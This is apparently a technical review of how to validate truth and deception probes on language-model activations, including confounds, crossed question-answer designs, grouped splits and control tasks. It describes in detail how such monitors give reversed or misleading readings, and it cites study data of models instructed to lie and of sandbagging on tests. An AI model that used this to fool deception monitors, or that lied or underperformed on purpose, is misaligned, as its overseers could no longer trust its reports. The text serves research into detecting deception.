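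Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive. The variance figures don't establish this, because the prompt is the only difference between the two classes and would account for the largest share of the variance whatever the probes detected. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* offers evidence that the probes seem to detect the deceptive prompt, whether or not the model lies. In 29% to 41% of the paper's "deceptive" examples, the model may have answered correctly despite the instruction. The probes detected these examples as easily as verified lies, with AUROCs of 0.998 and 1.000 in the 27-billion-parameter model.

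Jayabahu found that a probe can reverse even when its labels only mark which instruction the prompt contains, so a changed representation of truth can't be the cause. At layer 8 of Gemma-2-9B, a probe fitted to one pair of honest and deceptive instructions had an AUROC of 0.053 on another pair that made the same request in different words. The training pair had no negation words, while the test pair had strong verbal cues such as "truth" and "falsehood", so the early layers may mostly reflect vocabulary. By layer 20, every transfer between wordings had an AUROC above 0.96.

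It is even less clear whether such a probe detects actual lies. Among trials where Gemma had been told to lie, Jayabahu checked whether the probe ranked the lies above the truthful answers. Only two of five tests had enough answers of both kinds. At the final layer, one gave an AUROC of 0.607 and the other 0.080. The two tests differed in both the wording used to fit the probe and the wording used to test it, so the gap could come from a change in the probe, a change in the activations, or both.

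### Asking whether a statement is correct

A prompt can change the fitted direction without mentioning deception. The direction turned by almost 90° when Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple facts about cities and "Answer:" after them.

Their control experiments show that the question alone doesn't cause the change in direction. When they kept the question but removed "Answer:", the direction stayed close to the original. When they kept "Answer:" but replaced the question with "Read the following sentence" or a few random words, the direction still differed from the original in most layers, though less than with the question. Replacing the final colon with a full stop made little difference. The model is about to give an answer after "Answer:", so the probe may be picking up part of that answer, but the controls don't test this.

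These angles compare refitted probes, and Ying and colleagues found that nearly perpendicular probes can still rank statements alike. Poulis and colleagues therefore also applied the probes fitted to bare statements, unchanged, to the activations from the question prompt. Performance dropped sharply at some layers but not at others on simple and negated facts about cities. It was consistently much worse on statements that count cities in a list, and it declined without collapsing on arithmetic. The prompt changed the activations in ways that affect the original probes, but the size of the effect depends on the task and the layer.

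The question also improved transfer in some cases. Probes fitted to two-step arithmetic transferred poorly to facts about cities without the question, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with it. The two control prompts didn't have this effect, so the extra words alone don't explain it. Since these probes were fitted and tested under the same prompt, the gain could come from the model's activations, the probes' new weights or both.

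Poulis and colleagues traced the early-layer reversal on negated statements to both the model and the probe. At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B, the truth direction whose sign depends on negation explained about 38% of the truth-related variance, while the general truth direction explained about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and in later layers the general direction dominated. So the early activations distinguish true from false mostly in a way that reverses with "not". But a probe reverses only if its training data let it rely on that direction, as affirmative statements alone do.

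### Which tokens the probe averages

Many deception probes average activations over a response, and the choice of tokens can also affect the result. A small experiment posted on a forum in September 2026 gives a partial example. Its author fitted probes to role-played lies and tested them on sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. In five small models, the probes usually gave honest answers higher deception scores than deceptive ones, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273 for detecting deception.

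The role-play data were free-form dialogue and the sandbagging data were structured multiple-choice answers, so the author suspected that the format was responsible. The follow-up replaced each sandbagging response with a sentence in a fixed form that gave only the selected answer. It used 912 responses and Llama-3.2-3B, with one probe trained on activations averaged over the whole response and another on activations averaged over the last four tokens.

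| Tokens averaged | Original response | Fixed template |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Last four | 0.577 | 0.385 |

Each row keeps one probe frozen, so the template must have changed the activations that the probe reads. The template raised the AUROC in one row and lowered it in the other, and the difference between these changes was 0.400, with a 95% interval from 0.350 to 0.448. The difference was nearly the same (0.395) after the author fixed an error in how the code had formatted some training responses. Comparisons between the rows are harder to interpret, because both the averaged activations and the fitted probe differ.

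Format alone can't explain the reversal, because both probes still scored below 0.5 with the template. The template also removed the reasoning that had led to a response's "deceptive" label, so it changed much more than the format. The original responses came from a 70-billion-parameter model, and the small models only processed the text. The test covers one template and one held-out model, and in an earlier trial on Gemma-2-9B the template barely changed the whole-response score.

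A more basic problem is that the labels closely track which dataset a question came from. Nearly all the honest answers are to MMLU questions, and nearly all the deceptive ones are to questions from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, so a score based only on the dataset has an AUROC of 0.946. A probe that gave hazardous topics lower scores would therefore appear to reverse on deception without detecting anything about honesty. The template's opposite effects did appear within each dataset, but 21 deceptive MMLU answers and 29 honest WMDP answers are too few to rule out this explanation. The original reversal remains unexplained.

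## What remains when the answer is held fixed

The simplest way to test whether a probe responds only to the answer is to keep the answer the same and change the question. A researcher can put "Lima" after "What is the capital of Peru?" and after "What is the capital of Chile?", then compare the scores. The answer has the same letters, length and fame both times, but it is right only for Peru. A probe that responds only to the answer would give both the same score.

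### One answer, two questions

If "Lima" scores higher after the question about Peru than after another question, the word alone can't explain the difference. But the questions differ, and a probe might give higher scores to text about Peru. "Lima" is also a more likely continuation there, and "Lima" and "Peru" often occur together.

Marks and Tegmark used a pair like this to decide which activations to study. Their prompt ended with "The city of Chicago is in Canada", and replacing "Chicago" with "Toronto" made the statement true without changing its last word. They swapped activations between the two versions to see which ones affected whether the model called the statement true. One group that had an effect was at the last word and the full stop, where the text is identical in both versions. But an activation from the Toronto version could carry information about Toronto as well as truth,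 so the swap can't show which of the two caused the effect.

Researchers can also change the evidence instead of the question, as Schouten and colleagues did by keeping a statement the same and changing the premise before it. One of their probes, a variant of the label-free method of Burns and colleagues, barely responded to the premises on SNLI's picture descriptions. Its average score was 0.53 for statements the premise supported and 0.47 for those it contradicted, yet its accuracy was 63%. SNLI statements are known to contain cues to their own labels, and the probe apparently relied on those cues, which its accuracy alone would not have revealed.

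The test also needs a control in which the surrounding text changes but the answer's truth doesn't. In the same experiments, an unrelated picture description moved a logistic-regression probe's score about 1.1 times as far as the relevant one did. In *Not One Belief*, scores also rose for wrong answers whose text stayed the same. A score can therefore move while both the answer and its truth stay fixed, so a change between the Peru and Chile questions is hard to interpret without knowing how large that movement is.

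### One question, two answers

The converse test keeps the question and changes the answer, so nothing in the prompt can separate right answers from wrong ones. This matters in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, where the false responses in the original data came from models playing characters such as a flat-earther and the true ones came from the ordinary assistant, so the system prompt alone predicted the label perfectly. In a second version, both responses followed the same character prompt and question.

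The table gives AUROCs for telling true from false responses on Llama-3.3-70B, averaged over 15 characters.

| Probe fitted to | Different prompts | Same prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 |
| True and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| Statements and forced false answers (the paper's own probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 |

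The probe in the top row comes from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026). They ask the model whether it just lied and read the activation at its Yes or No. The probe's score of 0.328 is a clear reversal, but using the same prompt for both responses introduces new confounds. After a flat-earther prompt, the true response is less likely than the false one and goes against the instruction.

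Likelihood is an unlikely cause, because this probe scored 1.000 on the paper's likelihood test. Compliance looks more plausible, since the probe scored 0.141 on the compliance test. But on Gemma 4 31B, the same kind of probe was nearly perfect on all the paper's confounder tests and still scored 0.171 with the shared prompt, so something else must be involved. One possibility is that a model playing a flat-earther, when asked whether it lied, says Yes about a true reply and No about a false one. Comparing the probe's scores with those Yes and No replies would help check this.

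Keeping the question fixed also leaves truth confounded with the answer. If the right answer is Yes, the true response always implies Yes and the false one No. Using equal numbers of Yes and No questions removes this confound overall, but it doesn't remove differences in tone. In the paper's example about the Moon landing, the assistant cites expert consensus and the conspiracy theorist says that the government obviously faked it. A probe could tell these responses apart by style without using the question.

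### Changing both

A researcher can combine the two tests by pairing each of two questions with each of two answers. Suppose a probe's score is the sum of an effect of the question, an effect of the answer, and an amount k if the answer is correct. Then calculate:

D = s(Peru, Lima) + s(Chile, Santiago) − s(Chile, Lima) − s(Peru, Santiago) = 2k

Each question and each answer appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so their separate effects cancel. D can still be positive because of how a question and answer combine, such as how often "Lima" and "Peru" occur together or whether the model represents the answer as correct. Adding negated statements would help control for how often the words occur together.

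Weng and Huang (2026), in *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead*, used this kind of crossed design on models that judge whether a description fits a video. The videos show either an object hidden under one of three moving cups or a set of three switches. For each of 60 pairs of descriptions, they made two videos that start and end with identical frames. One description is right for the first video and the other for the second. The text input is the same for both videos, so a model can only get both right by using what happens in between.

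The models chose between the descriptions either directly, as measured by the probabilities of the letters A and B, or after writing out their reasoning. Weng and Huang counted how often a model got both videos of a pair right. A model that always prefers the same description would score 0%, and one that guesses would score 25% on average.

| Model | Direct, both right | Direct, scores shift the right way | With reasoning, both right |
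|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 9.2% | 72.5% | 100% |
| GLM-4.5V | 9.2% | 62.5% | 90% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 5.0% | 58.8% | 70% |
| Molmo2-8B | 1.7% | 54.2% | 25% |
| Guessing | 25% | 50% | 25% |

The direct judgments were right for 49% to 53% of individual videos, about the rate expected from guessing. A model that is right half the time but gets both videos right in only 9% of pairs must get exactly one right in about 82% of pairs, so the models were mostly choosing the same description whichever video they saw.

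The middle column gives the share of cases in which D is positive. D compares the gap between the two descriptions' scores across the two videos, so a fixed preference for one description cancels out. Qwen's scores moved in the right direction 72.5% of the time, but usually not far enough to change its choice. The results for InternVL and Molmo were consistent with chance.

A low direct score also doesn't show that a model lacks the ability. When Weng and Huang replaced the video with a written list of events, the models' direct judgments were correct for both items in only 10% to 12.5% of pairs. When they supplied the resulting sequence of states, all four models reached 100%, so the failure was in working out the states from the events.

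This study tests scores from the models' outputs, not probes on their activations, and its videos are simple diagrams with printed labels. But the design would carry over to probes. A researcher could freeze a probe, apply it after each of the four combinations, and calculate D from its scores.

### A check on 400 answers

Researchers often already have a set of answers and can't insert new ones. They can still check a probe by comparing only examples in which the model gave the same answer.

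A researcher fits a truth probe to honest answers, freezes it, and applies it to 400 Yes/No questions that a model has been told to answer falsely. The right answer is Yes for 200 questions and No for the other 200, and the model lies on 80% of each group. The probe scores each question by adding 2 points if the model answered Yes and 1 point if a faint truth signal is present. That signal is present for 70% of the questions whose right answer is Yes and 30% of those whose right answer is No, regardless of the model's answer.

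| Right answer | Answer given | Questions | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 40 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 28 |
| Yes | No | 160 | 48 | 112 | 0 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 160 | 0 | 0 | 112 | 48 |
| No | No | 40 | 28 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The truth AUROC is calculated from every pairing of a question whose right answer is Yes with one whose right answer is No. With 200 questions of each kind, there are 200 × 200 = 40,000 pairs.

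| Answers in the pair | Pairs | Ranked correctly | Ties | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both Yes | 6,400 | 3,136 | 2,688 | 0.70 |
| Both No | 6,400 | 3,136 | 2,688 | 0.70 |
| Different, both truthful | 1,600 | 1,600 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Different, both lies | 25,600 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| All pairs | 40,000 | 7,872 | 5,376 | 0.264 |

The pooled AUROC is (7,872 + 2,688) / 40,000 = 0.264, a substantial reversal. Among the Yes answers, it is (3,136 + 1,344) / 6,400 = 0.70, and the No answers give the same value. All of the reversal comes from pairs that compare a Yes with a No, where the answer's 2 points outweigh the truth signal's 1.

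An answer-only baseline, which records only whether the model said Yes, ranks 1,600 of 40,000 pairs correctly and ties on 12,800. Counting each tie as half, its AUROC is 8,000 / 40,000 = 0.20. If a probe scores 0.264 on the same pairs, the answer alone probably explains most of its reversal.

Results for the Yes and No groups should be reported separately, because a perfect correctness probe would have a truth AUROC of 1 among the Yes answers and 0 among the No answers, and the average of 0.5 would hide both.

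Answers with the same word can also differ in the probability the model gave that word. If the model gives Yes a higher probability when it is lying, a probe that tracks this probability could have a truth AUROC below 0.5 among the Yes answers. Comparing only answers with similar probabilities would reduce this problem.

### Splits that keep an answer together

The results change again if the researcher fits a new probe to these 400 answers, even though the activations and the truth signal are the same as when the frozen probe scored 0.264. Most Yes answers are now lies, so the new probe learns to treat Yes as evidence that the right answer is No. It ranks the 25,600 pairs of lies correctly and the 1,600 truthful pairs backward. With an ordinary random split and enough data, its AUROC would be about (4,480 + 4,480 + 25,600) / 40,000 = 0.864. Using the answer alone would give 0.80.

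A grouped split keeps every occurrence of an answer in the same fold. With only two possible answers, the researcher fits a probe to the Yes answers and tests it on the No answers, then does the reverse. Because the answer doesn't vary in training, the probe can learn only the truth signal. Its AUROC is about 0.70 in both directions.

But this split can also cause a reversal, because a probe that learns correctness from the Yes answers will rank false statements above true ones on the No answers. A reversal under this split is therefore not evidence that the probe detects the answer.

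Grouping works better when there are many different answers, and it then prevents the reversals caused by memorized answer strings. To keep the questions together as well, the researcher can put all four pairings of Peru and Chile with Lima and Santiago in one fold.

Different answers can still share a property that correlates with the label, such as fame or an opening negation. A classifier that sees only the answer text, tested on the same folds, shows how much such properties could contribute. In Weng and Huang's study of natural videos, for example, a wrong description says that an event in the video never happened. InternVL chose the right description 86.5% of the time with the video and 74.6% without it, so the video wasn't needed for much of its accuracy. Qwen's accuracy fell from 66.6% to 8.3% without the video.

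This also affected which model looked best. InternVL had the highest accuracy on such denials, but on wrong descriptions that kept the event and changed a detail, it was 8.9 percentage points less accurate than the model chosen using descriptions of that kind.

### When a combination never occurs

Comparing examples with the same answer requires both truthful examples and lies among them. In the invented dataset, the standard error of each within-answer AUROC is about 0.04. If the model lied on 99% of the questions, each answer would have only two truthful examples, and the standard error would be about 0.16. If it lied on every question, the comparison would be impossible.

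Regression can't separate an answer effect from a truth effect when the model always lies. Suppose such a model's average score is 3 when it says Yes and 1 when it says No. The gap of 2 fits equally well with an answer effect of 2 and no truth effect, an answer effect of 5 and a truth effect of 3, or no answer effect and a truth effect of −2. A common remedy is to penalize large coefficients, which would split the gap into an answer effect of about 1 and a truth effect of about −1. The apparent reversed truth signal would be a product of the penalty.

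The ally trials in *The Truth Was Never Gone* have the same problem, and no correction based on those trials alone could solve it.

A milder version arises when only one combination is missing. Cooney and colleagues train their probe on models that are honest, that lie and admit it, or that lie and deny it. They sensibly discard cases in which an honest model says it lied, since that reply is false, but this means every Yes to "Did you lie?" in the training data comes from a liar. If half of the liars admit it, a score based only on whether the model said Yes has an AUROC of 0.75 for lying. The liars who deny it are more informative because they say No, as the honest models do.

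Cooney and colleagues also reversed what Yes means. The table gives the median balanced accuracy across their models, where balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest replies.

| Follow-up question | Yes means | Median balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "Did you lie in the last message?" | lied | 0.82 |
| "Were you being honest with that response?" | honest | 0.79 |
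| "Was the answer you just gave truthful?" | honest | 0.79 |

The similar results don't show that the probes ignore the answer word, because each question had its own probe. One probe could learn that Yes means a lie and another that Yes means honesty. A better test would apply the probe trained on "Did you lie?" unchanged to "Were you being honest?" If it relies on the answer word, its predictions should reverse. The secret-bit game's random letter codes and Lu's X/Y labels address the same problem by changing which symbol stands for which answer.

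Some indirect evidence suggests that these probes use more than the word. Half of the prompts that induced lies in the test also told the model to keep up the lie when challenged. If the models given that instruction all said No, the other lying models all said Yes and the honest models all said No, a probe using only the word would have a balanced accuracy of ½(0.5 + 1) = 0.75. The median of 0.82 is higher, but the 0.75 figure assumes that the models followed the instruction, and some may have confessed.

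### Removing the answer from the activations

Another approach is to remove the direction along which activations encode the answer, then test whether a probe can still detect the truth. This also depends on having data with the right combinations of answer and truth.

Suppose that a model's activation shifts by (2, 0) when it answers Yes instead of No, and by (0, 1) when the correct answer is Yes instead of No. If the model always lies, it answers Yes only when the correct answer is No, so its Yes and No answers differ on average by (2, −1). A researcher might mistake this difference for the answer direction and remove it, leaving only the perpendicular direction, (1, 2). The answer and the truth each contribute 2/√5, or about 0.89, along that direction.

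So the remaining direction contains equal amounts of the answer signal and the truth signal. The two add up when the model answers honestly, which makes a probe on this direction look like an excellent truth probe, but they cancel when the model lies, and the probe detects nothing. A researcher could easily and mistakenly conclude that the truth signal disappears when the model lies.

Balanced data would avoid this mistake, but the answer may also be encoded along other directions. *The Truth Was Never Gone* calls its removal of one output direction "a limited control". Removing several directions did not eliminate the secret bit, and there is no reason to expect an answer to be easier to remove.

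### Control tasks and wider criteria

A probe may also do well because it is flexible enough to memorize its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed testing for this with control tasks, in which a probe learns to predict a random label assigned to each word. A probe's "selectivity" is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For truth probes, a researcher could give "Lima", "Santiago" and every other answer a random label. If a probe learns these labels as easily as the real ones, its accuracy on the real task is weak evidence of how the model represents truth.

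High selectivity doesn't rule out an answer-identity confound. A probe that detects whether an answer opens with a negation might fail to predict random labels but still do well on real labels that correlate with negation. When the only answers are Yes and No, there is also almost nothing to memorize.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad list selectivity as one of five criteria for a valid truth probe. The other four are correlation (the probe works on new examples from the same dataset), generalization (it works on other datasets), manipulation (adding its direction to the activations changes the model's output), and locality (the change occurs mostly for the words that matter to truth).

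One experiment tests manipulation and locality together. After the prompt "The city of Riga is in", it pushes the activation both ways along the probe's direction and measures the log-probability of the right completion and of a random one of the same length. Suppose one push raises the log-probability of "Latvia" by 0.9 and of the random completion by 0.5, while the opposite push lowers them by 0.7 and 0.4. The effect specific to the right completion is (0.9 − 0.5) + (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.7.

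Across 48 model-dataset combinations, the standardized effect was 0.439 for the paper's own probe, 0.411 for a probe using the method of Bürger and colleagues, and 0.155 for difference of means. These figures are absolute values, so a direction would also count as a success if pushing toward "true" made the right completion less likely. A direction could also score well by favoring any plausible country over random text. Using another country, such as "Estonia", as the control would be a stricter test of whether the direction concerns truth.

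Rewording complements the fixed-answer test by changing the text while keeping the truth the same. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* added typos, changed the word order and translated statements into French and Spanish. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had AUROCs of at least 0.96 on the original simple true/false statements, but their scores fell as the rewording made the text less probable. The model's own true/false judgments worsened faster than the probes did.

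The paper reports results from new probes trained and tested on each reworded version, so the decline can't come from applying an old probe to unfamiliar wording. The decline suggests that the activations separate true from false less well, but it doesn't show how much a frozen probe's score for a given statement would change. Translation and typos can also alter the answer's text, so a test that holds the answer fixed would have to reword only the question.
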